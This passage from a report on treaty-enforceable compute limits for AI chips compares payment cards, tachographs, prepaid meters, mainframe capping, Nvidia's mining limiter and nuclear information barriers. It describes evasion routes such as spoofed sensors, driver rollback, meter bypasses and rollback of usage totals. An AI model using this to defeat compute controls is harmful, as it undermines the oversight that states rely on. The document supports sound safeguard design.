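Even this short rule is ambiguous. Many programming languages treat "a and b or c" as "(a and b) or c", which would allow five payments of any size. The EU's banking regulator, the EBA, describes €50 as the limit for an individual payment. It told one bank that the choice is only between the total and the count, and that a bank can decide in advance which to use. The choice matters because five payments of €45 satisfy (c) but not (b), while ten payments of €10 satisfy (b) but not (c).

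Condition (b) also refers only to *previous* payments. Read literally, it lets a customer who has already spent €150 make one more payment of €50, bringing the total to €200. The EBA's explanation adds up all the payments instead. The earlier Cedar budget policy avoids this problem by adding the requested amount to the total before comparing it with the limit.

Banks have also had to ask which events affect the running total. Only completed payments count toward it. According to the EBA, entering a PIN in a shop or at a cash machine resets the total, but authenticating an online purchase does not. Treaty drafters would face similar questions, such as whether work counts if the job crashes before producing a result.

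Chip payment cards can themselves limit payments when a shop's terminal has no connection to the bank. They follow the EMV specifications, which the industry body EMVCo maintains. EMVCo's *EMV® Chip At A Glance* (2022) reports nearly 12 billion cards in use.

EMVCo's *EMV 4.4 Book 3 Application Specification* (2022) describes how the offline limit works. The card has a transaction counter that only goes up, and it stores the counter's value from the last online transaction. The terminal subtracts the stored value from the current one and compares the difference with two limits the bank put on the card. Above the lower limit, the terminal should contact the bank. If it can't, it may still accept payments until the upper limit, after which the bank can require it to refuse them. The count restarts after an online transaction in which the card authenticates the bank.

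In an example from the Smart Card Alliance's *Card Payments Roadmap in the United States* (2013), the lower limit is three transactions and the upper limit is five. The bank can set limits on the total amount as well, such as $50 and $100. If the last online transaction was number 54, the limits on the count work like this:

| Transaction | Count since the last online one | Terminal with a connection | Terminal without a connection |
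|---|---|---|---|
| 55 to 57 | 1 to 3 | May accept offline | May accept offline |
| 58 and 59 | 4 and 5 | Asks the bank | May accept offline |
| 60 | 6 | Asks the bank | Refuses |

An AI chip could use two limits in the same way. It would request a new licence at the lower limit and stop at the upper one, so a short network failure would not interrupt an honest owner's work.

The terminal treats both limits as exceeded if the card fails to supply either counter value, or if the transaction counter is no higher than it was at the last online transaction. The second condition would reveal a crude rollback. But if the bank has not put both limits on the card, the terminal skips the limit check.

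Terminals may also keep a short log to catch customers who split a large purchase into small ones. The terminal adds the new payment to the most recent one by the same card and checks whether the sum reaches the shop's offline limit. With a limit of €100, it would catch two payments of €60 but miss three of €40, because it never adds more than two payments together. Terminals can compensate by sending randomly chosen payments to the bank, choosing those just below the limit more often.

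A card gets its power from the terminal, so it can't run a clock between transactions. *credit card details help*, a guide for users of a card-reading app, tells them to ask their bank about daily or weekly limits. It adds that cards now rarely contain useful counters because most transactions take place online. Banks have thus moved much of the counting from the device to the issuer, as the licence designs for AI chips do.

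*More is Less* (Pavlides, Clee and colleagues, 2025) found that features different companies had added independently to the specifications interacted in ways that let attackers bypass payment restrictions.

The UK has since abolished its own contactless limits, which were £100 per payment and either £300 in total or five payments in a row. From March 2026, the country's financial regulator, the FCA, lets banks skip the PIN for any payment they judge to pose a "low level of risk", under its *Technical Standards (Strong Customer Authentication and Common and Secure Methods of Communication)* (2025). The FCA wanted to give banks more flexibility, and went ahead although 84% of the members of the public who responded were opposed, according to its *Handbook Notice No 136* (2025).

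The FCA expected most banks to keep their existing limits at first, partly because they must still reimburse customers for most unauthorized payments. Banks therefore pay for many of their own mistakes in judging risk. A government that approved a training run by one of its own companies would not bear all of the consequences, so rival states would have more reason to insist on a fixed limit.

### Driving-time recorders

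A tachograph records when a truck is moving and who is driving it. *Regulation (EC) No 561/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006) relies on digital tachographs to enforce limits on driving time, and new trucks in the EU have had them since May 2006. The AETR, a United Nations treaty, applies similar rules to international road transport in an area that extends beyond the EU.

According to EU Monitor, the limits cover several periods at once. A driver may drive for up to nine hours a day, or ten hours on up to two days a week. The weekly limit is 56 hours, and the limit for any two consecutive weeks is 90 hours. After four and a half hours of driving, the driver must take a 45-minute break.

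The two-week limit looks like a rolling window, but the regulation defines a week as running from Monday to Sunday. The window therefore moves forward a whole week at a time. Consider a driver who drives nine hours on each of these days, after resting until the first Thursday:

| Week | Days driven | Hours in the week | Hours in this week and the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thursday to Sunday | 36 | Not shown |
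| 2 | Monday, Tuesday, Friday, Saturday, Sunday | 45 | 81 |
| 3 | Monday to Wednesday | 27 | 72 |

The driver never exceeds 90 hours in two consecutive calendar weeks, yet drives for 108 hours in the 14 days from the first Thursday to the last Wednesday. A compute treaty that counted in calendar weeks would have the same gap. Road safety officials can tolerate the gap in driving rules because the daily limits and compulsory rests still prevent long periods without sleep.

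A sealed unit in the truck receives signals from a motion sensor on the gearbox, and each driver inserts a personal smart card. The card carries the driver's record from one truck to another, so a driver can't get a new allowance by changing trucks. The 2006 regulation provides for checks on the current day and the previous 28 days, and the EU has since extended the period to 56 days. The record must therefore cover several weeks, even though no driving limit applies to more than two weeks.

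EU rules require manufacturers to have the units certified under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, at level EAL4 with additional tests against highly skilled attackers. The standard is demanding for a mass-produced device, but it covers the product's design and not every way of installing it in a truck.

Some owners have attacked the sensor instead of the unit's memory, using magnets to disturb its signal so that the unit recorded a rest while the truck was moving. In 2009 the European Commission changed the technical rules to require new units to compare the sensor's signal with a second source of motion data, such as satellite positioning. An AI chip's meter could similarly check its count of operations against the chip's power use, although the comparison would be less exact.

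A motion sensor cannot detect whether the driver of a parked truck is resting or loading it, so drivers have to record loading work separately. Drivers can also borrow a colleague's card, which puts correct driving times on the wrong person's record. A rule for an AI chip would have the same problem if it depended on which company was using the chip or for what purpose.

The tachograph does not stop the truck when the driver reaches a limit. Instead, officers check the records at the roadside. A directive sets minimum levels for these checks, according to a summary on Parltrack, a website that tracks EU legislation. This makes the system a form of verification, like the agreements described earlier, and it depends on authorities that can physically examine trucks and punish violations.

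### Prepaid electricity meters

A prepaid electricity meter is the closest everyday equivalent of a chip with a usage allowance. The customer buys electricity in advance and receives a 20-digit number, called a token, to type into the meter. The meter authenticates the token, adds the credit to the customer's balance and deducts from it as the household uses electricity. When the credit runs out, the meter cuts off the supply.

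The STS Association maintains the standard for these tokens. Enlit World's *TID rollover countdown* reports that about 70 million meters used it before the 2024 update. The meters need no connection to the utility. The IEC (2014), which publishes an international version of the standard, describes a one-way system that transfers credit and other information from the point of sale to the meter. A data centre behind a data diode could receive chip licences in a similar way.

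The vending system gives each token an identifier to prevent customers from using it twice. The identifier is the number of minutes from a fixed base date to the time of sale. In an example from the STS Association's *Token Identifier (TID)*, a token sold at 15:49 on 11 December 2016 has the identifier 12,593,749 when counted from the start of 1993. The manufacturer CLOU explains that the meter stores identifiers to detect repeats. The meter also rejects tokens that are too old, and it doesn't need a trusted clock of its own for this check because the authenticated token contains the time of sale.

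The identifier has 24 bits, so it can count 16,777,215 minutes, or almost 32 years. Counting from 1993, it returned to zero on 24 November 2024. A meter that had not received an update would treat any new token as an old one and reject it. The household could use its remaining credit, but would then lose power, as Enlit World's *D-day for prepay meter TID rollover* explains.

Clearing the stored identifiers alone would have let customers reuse tokens from previous years, so utilities also had to change each meter's cryptographic key to invalidate the old tokens. Somebody had to do this at every meter in person, although customers could do it themselves, according to Engineering News' *Industry body pioneers awareness programme to upgrade vending systems*. The new identifiers count from 2014 and will run out in 2045.

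One more bit would have doubled the original period to about 64 years. But a token contains 66 bits, the most that can fit into 20 decimal digits, so the designers would have had to lengthen the token or shorten another field. They later defined three base dates so that utilities could repeat the update.

The failure was safe for the utilities, because no one would get free electricity, but potentially serious for customers who had paid. In a treaty, a state that controlled the update could also use it as leverage, by withholding it and waiting for a rival's chips to stop. AI chips will probably not last 32 years, but the licence format might, so inspectors should work out when every counter in it will run out. They should also check how to clear a chip's memory without making old licences valid again.

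The meter measures only the electricity that passes through it. If a household connects its appliances to the supply ahead of the meter, it pays nothing for the electricity they use, even though every counter is correct. A chip has a similar weakness if its compute meter does not cover all of its arithmetic units.

### IBM's four-hour average

Companies that use IBM mainframes can limit their average processor use over the past four hours, measured in MSUs (millions of service units per hour). Sinram's *Capping, Capping, and Capping* (2014) lists limiting software cost as one reason for such caps, along with technical reasons such as protecting one part of the machine from another. The owner often wants the limit to work, so mainframes provide better evidence about rolling-window rules than about resistance to cheating.

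The method is a small version of the 30-day window described earlier. According to Value-4IT's *z/OS Soft Capping*, the system keeps 48 five-minute readings and averages them. The machine can go far above the limit for short periods as long as the average stays below it. When the average exceeds the limit, the system restricts use until the average has dropped far enough, according to Broadcom's *Usage Guidelines*.

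In an IBM example, a group of workloads has a limit of 50 MSU but uses about 60 until its four-hour average passes 50. The table extends this example, assuming that the 48 earlier readings are all zero and that the restriction holds use at exactly 50.

| Time since the start | Current use | Four-hour average | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 60 | 15 | No restriction |
| 3 hours 20 minutes | 60 | 50 | The average reaches the limit |
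| 3 hours 25 minutes | 60 | 51.3 | The restriction begins |
| 4 hours | 50 | 58.5 | The average peaks |
| 7 hours 25 minutes | 50 | 50 | The average returns to the limit |

The average keeps rising after the restriction begins because readings of zero are still dropping out of the window. To keep the average at 50 or below, the system would have to stop all work for 40 minutes after reaching the limit. It could then allow 60 MSU again once the readings of 60 began to drop out.

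A faster burst would cause a larger excess. At 600 MSU, the machine would reach an average of 50 after 20 minutes. If the restriction took effect five minutes later and held the machine to 50 for the rest of the four hours, the average would reach 107, more than twice the limit and slightly worse than the worst case for a reset counter.

When a customer's use exceeds the cap, IBM's reporting tool records the cap instead, so the customer does not pay for the excess (IBM, *Are You Using the Right 4-Hour Rolling Average*, 2019). A treaty body could not undo extra computation by changing a report, so a restriction that starts late would not be strict enough for a compute limit.

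Companies have found the rolling average useful enough to build their billing and planning around it, but IntelliMagic's *MLC Capping 101* refers to a newer IBM pricing scheme that does not use it.

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia introduced its Lite Hash Rate limiter with the RTX 3060 graphics card to discourage cryptocurrency miners from buying cards meant for gamers. According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs*, the limiter detected Ethereum mining and slowed the card down. This conditional rule didn't require a total of past use, but it did require recognizing the workload.

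Nvidia had said that the driver, chip and firmware would authenticate one another to stop users from removing the limit. It had also said that reinstalling an older driver would not restore full mining speed, as XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked* reported. About a month after the card's release, Nvidia published a developer driver that accidentally removed the limit in some configurations. It withdrew the driver, but other websites already had copies, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*.

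PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* reported that outsiders later found partial ways around the limiter and, after about a year, a complete one. A new driver restored the limit, but Mui's *NVIDIA Restores Cryptocurrency Mining Limiter in GeForce RTX 30 Series* reported that users could return to the previous version. One tester's RTX 3060 mined at 25 million calculations per second with the new driver and 46 million with an unlocked driver.

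This was a rollback of the software, not of a usage record. Petrie and Aarne would put a minimum firmware version in each chip licence, which could make an owner install a corrected version. This would not help until the issuer noticed the mistake, and it might not help at all if the faulty version let the chip run without a licence.

The limiter became obsolete when Ethereum stopped relying on graphics cards in 2022. Nvidia removed it about a month later, less than two years after introducing it. Classifiers that recognize AI training could also become obsolete if developers adopt new training methods, and developers who wanted to evade a treaty would have a reason to look for such methods.

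### How far the experience carries over

| System | What it must remember | Main problem | Where the problem lay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment cards | Payments since the last authentication or online transaction | Ambiguous conditions and conflicting features | Rule and software |
| Tachographs | Several weeks of driving and rest | False motion signals and borrowed driver cards | Sensor and driver identification |
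| Prepaid meters | Remaining credit and token identifiers | The identifier ran out after 32 years | Size of the time counter |
| IBM mainframes | 48 readings | The average can rise well above the limit | Method of enforcement |
| Nvidia's mining limiter | No past use | Accidental removal, outside attacks and older drivers | Software and choice of workload |

Cards, tachographs and meters have used stored records for many years, so a rule that depends on past use is practical on a mass-produced device. None of the main problems in the table came from owners erasing a protected total. This is weak evidence that such totals are safe, because owners may have had easier ways to cheat and companies have little reason to publicize successful attacks.

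The mining limiter needed the least memory of the five systems and lasted the shortest time. Its record is evidence against relying on workload recognition and easily replaced software, but it is weaker evidence about a guarantee processor in a secure enclosure. Nvidia was trying to influence who bought its graphics cards, and did not have to convince a hostile government that the cards could never mine at full speed.

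In all five cases, the organization that ran the system could also tolerate some failures. A bank can cancel a card and absorb the loss, and a utility can send someone to inspect a meter. One unlocked H100 would do little harm, since it would take about 32 years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, but the same software flaw might unlock 100,000 chips. The treaty parties would have to worry more about a single method that worked on all the devices at once than about the average number of broken devices.

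A state would have far greater resources than a truck driver or a household. It could buy thousands of identical chips to practise on, order a manufacturer to help, and keep inspectors away while its engineers worked. Some safeguards around everyday devices would also disappear, because they depend on the state's own police, courts and regulators. Under the AETR, the closest of these examples to a compute treaty, officers can stop a foreign truck in their own country and examine its tachograph, but a data centre stays on its owner's territory.

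These devices also don't require customers to agree on who writes the rules. A cardholder accepts the bank's limits as a condition of having the card, and a household can't demand the meter's source code or a veto over its next update. Rival states would want both, and each would have to let the other examine the devices without revealing how to defeat them.

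## Inspection devices that rival states built for arms control

Nuclear weapons experts have worked on a similar problem since the late 1980s. Before a country dismantles a warhead, an inspector can check that it is genuine by measuring the radiation it gives off. But a detailed measurement would reveal the warhead's design, which nuclear states keep secret. Laboratories in several countries have therefore built *information barriers*, devices that measure a warhead, analyse the data inside a sealed case and show only a yes or a no.

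A guarantee processor could work much like an information barrier, reporting to a rival only whether a chip's owner has kept to a limit. Information barriers are the closest precedent because two states that distrust each other must both accept the same device.

### What the host and the inspector each need

The host, which owns the warhead, must be sure that the device cannot leak secrets, even if it malfunctions. The inspector must be sure that the answer comes from a real measurement and that the host has no hidden switch to change it. In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) call the host's checks certification and the inspector's checks authentication.

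A device supplied by the inspector might contain a hidden transmitter, while the host could rig a device it supplied itself. Glaser explained in Princeton University's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) that a country that owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room "can design a machine that always gives you a green light".

Under the INF and START treaties on nuclear missiles, inspectors used their own radiation detectors. Seager, Mitchell and colleagues (2001) argue in *Trusted Radiation Identification System* that the host has to supply an information barrier, because protecting its secrets takes priority. That makes it harder to convince the inspector, who may want to take the device apart after the measurement, which the host can hardly allow once the device has processed secret data. Whiteson and MacArthur (1999), in *Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration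 Attribute Measurement System with Information Barrier*, describe protecting the host's secrets and convincing the inspector as "generally competing and mutually exclusive" goals.

### The American template system

Some barriers check a warhead's *attributes*, such as whether it contains more than an agreed mass of plutonium. Others compare its radiation with a *template*, a stored measurement of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine.

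The Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS), from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, uses templates. A steel plate separates its two computers inside a welded steel case. The "red" computer handles the secret measurement, and the "black" one operates the keypad and display. Once the measurement begins, the two can exchange only whole-number codes, each standing for a fixed command or message.

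To check the software, the inspector types in a number, and TRIS calculates a hash from that number and all its code. The result must match the hash from an identical device whose code the inspector knows to be correct. An electromagnetic scan, which takes about ten minutes, checks the case for repaired holes and identifies it by the random crystal pattern in its welds.

Merkle, Weber and colleagues (2010), in *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System*, report that one logic chip in the first version contained data that the software check did not cover. The manufacturer's tools could read the data, but the engineers could not easily authenticate those tools, so they wrote their own. Sandia has continued to develop the system. Hamel, Hammon and colleagues (2024), in *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)*, describe a version with the two computers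 in separate cases and circuit boards positioned so that inspectors can examine them by radiography.

### Devices that two countries developed or tested together

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency proposed the Trilateral Initiative on verifying material from nuclear weapons. One result was a barrier called AVNG. According to Smith's *AVNG*, all three took part in the initial design, the United States paid for the final system, and the Russian laboratory VNIIEF built it. *AVNG System Demonstration* (2010) reports that American and Russian observers attended a demonstration in June 2009.

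AVNG checked whether a container held plutonium, whether the plutonium's mass exceeded 2 kg, and whether its ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1 (*AVNG System Objectives and Concept*, 2010). In this report's terms, these rules are stateless because the result for one container does not depend on any earlier container.

American experts had earlier shown a Russian delegation another barrier system, which measured a classified plutonium item without releasing secrets, according to *Results of Gamma-Ray Measurements from a Recent Demonstration for Russian Technical Experts*. The Russians chose a sample for a repeat measurement and later examined the equipment closely. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration* reports that the hosts also showed that the system shut down if anyone tried to breach the barrier.

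Britain and Norway began working together in 2007. They are allies, so their project is weaker evidence about rivals, but Britain could not legally share warhead secrets with Norway, which has no nuclear weapons. According to the UK-Norway Initiative (2010), they tested two jointly designed prototypes in a 2009 exercise. A later device checked whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 was above an agreed threshold. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports tests of the device on real plutonium at Dounreay, Scotland, in 2012, after which the engineers improved its accuracy.

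The partners wrote the software twice to find out which version was easier to authenticate, once in the high-level language Ada and once in assembly language, which is much closer to the processor's own instructions. With Ada, the inspector also has to trust the compiler that translates it, as with the Lean version of Cedar.

For security reasons, the British hosts of a 2010 exercise withheld the building's plans and would not discuss how the warhead container was made. The Norwegian inspectors therefore could not judge how vulnerable the seals and detector were, or whether the hosts could fake the measurement. Better software could not have solved this problem. Inspectors of a data centre would have a similar problem if they could examine the guarantee processor but not the wiring around it.

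Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that joint design can help both sides gain confidence if they agree in detail on the data, the analysis, the hardware and the software. They describe their barrier as a research tool that would be difficult to use in practice. Aarne and Petrie also favour joint design for parts of a guarantee processor system, because a designer who had to justify every choice to a rival would have more trouble hiding a weakness.

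### A measuring device with a 1970s processor

Kütt and Glaser tried to make a barrier simple enough for both sides to understand completely. They used an Apple IIe home computer, whose 6502 processor dates from the 1970s and has 4,237 transistors. An H100 has about 19 million times as many. The barrier's program is about 4,000 bytes long and needs less than 1,500 bytes of additional memory, far less than the policy engines described earlier.

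The device counts 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes, and sorts them by energy into 12 broad bands. It then compares the count in each band, Mᵢ, with the template's count, Tᵢ:

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ.

If the template has 10,000 counts in a band and the new measurement has 10,200, that band adds 4 to the score. A low total means a match. Kütt and Glaser made 150 measurements of a cobalt source and 150 of the same source with a little caesium added, and the scores clearly separated the two. They set the pass mark at 100 for the test, but the parties to a real inspection would have to negotiate the pass mark.

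They give two reasons to trust old hardware. A machine this limited has little room for a hidden program, and nobody making processors forty years ago could have planned a flaw to defeat a device that did not yet exist. The second reason applies only if the processor really is old. The 6502 is still being made, so a state could produce a new copy with extra circuits.

Inspectors could look for such circuits by comparing the processor with others of its kind. Researchers have reconstructed the processor's complete circuit from high-resolution photographs, and a separate project built a replica from individual transistors. Kütt and Glaser proposed X-raying the processor in the device and comparing the images with the known design, or finding a way to prove the processor's age.

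This would not work for an advanced AI chip. Harack, Trager and colleagues report in *Verification for International AI Governance* that there is no known way to image all of such a chip's transistors without destroying it, or to prove that two such chips are identical. They say inspectors can reliably image older chips that have a single layer of larger transistors.

A 6502 processor could keep a chip's usage total, but it could not inspect the chip's data. At one byte per cycle and a million cycles per second, it would be 100,000 times too slow for an 800-gigabit-per-second link. The circuit that checks signatures in Petrie's security blocks has more than eight times as many transistors as a 6502. A simple processor might therefore hold the total while faster hardware did the metering, but rivals would still have to trust that hardware.

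### How far the projects got

| System | Who built it | What it checks | Most advanced use |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIS | United States | Match with a template | Prototypes for treaty inspections |
| AVNG | Russia, with American funding | Three plutonium attributes | Demonstration to both countries in 2009 |
| UK–Norway barrier | Both countries | Plutonium isotope ratio | Laboratory tests on plutonium |
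| 6502 device | Princeton researchers | Match with a template | Laboratory tests on cobalt and caesium |

Inspectors have not used any of these barriers to verify a warhead in a treaty inspection. Since 1994, the United States has used a related template system to identify plutonium components in containers at its Pantex weapons plant, but it did not have to convince a foreign inspector there.

Kütt and Glaser blame a lack of trust in the electronics for keeping these devices out of treaty use. Another reason may be that no treaty required such measurements, so governments had no deadline for accepting a design. Simpler equipment was used under the INF treaty, whose success Harack and colleagues credit to a device that let the United States confirm that missiles leaving a Soviet facility complied. Development of that device began years before the treaty was signed.

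### What the barriers remember

The designers of information barriers tried to make devices store as little data as possible. *Use of Information Barriers to Protect Classified Information* (MacArthur, Johnson and colleagues, 1998) recommends minimizing the data that a device keeps between inspections and encrypting any secret data it has to keep. *Technical Statement of Work for the Attribute Measurement System with Information Barrier* (MacArthur, Fillmore and colleagues, 2001) specifies a device for Russia's Mayak plutonium store. The device had to erase the data from each measurement after checking the corresponding attribute, and its gamma-ray analyser could not contain rewritable memory that kept data without power.

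TRIS follows the same principle. Its engineers replaced the backup battery in the detector's analyser with a resistor so that the analyser would lose its data when switched off.

Designers of information barriers try to eliminate records that survive a power cut, so cutting the power protects the host's secrets, and the inspector can repeat the measurement. A cumulative budget on a chip needs a total that survives power cuts, so its designers would have to protect that kind of record.

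A template is the main exception, because the device needs it for every comparison. The host and the inspector each give TRIS a secret random number, and the red computer combines them into a signing key that neither side can work out alone. The red computer signs the template with this key and saves it on a separate write-once memory chip. The key is lost when the power goes off.

An old signed copy of a template does no harm because the template never changes, but a usage total changes, so it would still need protection against rollback.

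Stored templates are also a security risk. Hamel (2019) writes in *Physical Encryption of Sensitive Gamma-Ray Templates* that any system that captures a warhead's spectrum might leak it, even with an information barrier. Hamel considers measuring the warhead together with other radioactive material, so that the recorded spectrum would no longer be secret. A chip could similarly hide its use by deducting the same amount from its allowance every hour, whether it was busy or idle. The total would then show only how long the chip had been switched on, but idle hours would also use up the owner's allowance.

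### Keeping a usage total secret

A record of computation can reveal military or commercial activity. Hourly readings over 30 days could show when a company began a large training run, or when a military agency's data centre became unusually busy. A cumulative total reveals less, and an instantaneous cap requires no record. Confidentiality is therefore a reason to store less, although enforcing a limit on past use requires some record of that use.

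The main counter-argument is that the device can keep its record sealed and report only whether the owner is within the limit. There is a precedent in *Information Barrier Functional Requirements* (MacArthur and Whiteson, 1998), which considers a plutonium store that would receive material while inspectors were away. The system there could keep some classified data, as long as the host could not change it and the inspectors could not read it. Both sides could read the archive of red and green lights, but neither could alter it.

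The requirements that Whiteson and MacArthur wrote a year later for the American demonstration allowed no classified data in the archive. That device did not need to store such data because it did not have to add up its measurements. A chip with a budget must keep a running total, so the 1998 arrangement is the better model for it.

Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a total if inspectors can choose the question. Suppose a chip has a budget of 2,600 hours, and the device shows whether the chip's use is above any figure the inspector names. Twelve questions, each halving the remaining range, would reveal the chip's use to the nearest hour. To prevent this, the parties would have to fix the question in advance and limit how often anyone could ask it. A device that stops the chip at its limit would also reveal that the chip had reached the limit, if a rival could tell that the chip had stopped.

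The device would have to hide the remaining allowance too. With an exact 30-day window, changes in the allowance would gradually reveal an idle chip's past use, as explained earlier. A token bucket reveals less, because its level doesn't show any earlier work once it is full again.

The owner could instead keep the log and give inspectors only a hash of it, as in Cankaya's scheme. Harack and colleagues call this a *cryptographic commitment*. The owner would have to add a long random number to the log before hashing it. Otherwise, an inspector who knew the log contained only a whole number of hours up to 2,600 could hash all 2,601 possibilities to find the match. A commitment would suit later verification, but a device that enforces a limit still needs the total itself.

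For a single total, sealing seems a reasonable answer to the confidentiality objection. The total is probably less sensitive than a warhead design, and a rival may already be able to estimate it from a data centre's power use. Hourly records are harder to justify, especially for military chips.

### One measurement compared with years of use

A barrier makes a short measurement while both sides watch. A guarantee processor would run for years in a data centre that its owner controls, and it would have to keep working after its rules change. These differences would make some of the methods that make barriers trustworthy much harder to apply to a guarantee processor.

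The Mayak design had an open mode, in which inspectors could follow every step of a measurement on an unclassified object, and a closed mode for secret objects. If a device has no clock and keeps no record between measurements, a successful test is fairly good evidence about the next measurement. A device that keeps a running total could count correctly for 500 hours and then begin to undercount, and a 100-hour test would miss this. Inspectors could set the total to 500 hours before testing, but the function that sets it would then need to be protected against the owner.

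Inspectors would have more choice of test with chips than with plutonium. Whiteson and MacArthur doubt that inspectors could arrange a truly blind test of a barrier, because the host controls and tracks the plutonium. But an inspector could bring a new computation to a data centre and know exactly how many operations it should take.

Repairs are difficult once a device holds secrets. MacArthur, Johnson and colleagues warn that a barrier's internal parts may remain classified after it has measured a secret object, so the manufacturer's technicians probably could not service them. A guarantee processor with a record of military usage would raise the same concern. Its owner could transfer the total to a replacement and erase the old device before handing it over, but inspectors would have to make sure the erasure did not remove evidence of tampering.

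Barriers can also do without most software updates. TRIS stores its programs on chips that nobody can rewrite while they are inside the case, and Kütt and Glaser considered putting theirs on punched cards. Whiteson and MacArthur recognized that a system used for many years would need new parts and upgrades, but allowed maintenance only with both parties represented.

That would be slow for a large data centre. Scanning 100,000 cases at ten minutes each would take one scanner about 16,700 hours, or roughly eight working years. Merkle and colleagues tested a heat-imaging method that found all but the smallest repaired hole within seconds, which would help with checking the cases but not the new software. Changing a number within a signed template, as described earlier, would be more practical than opening each device, but the parties would still have to trust the code that accepted the change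 and preserved the old total.
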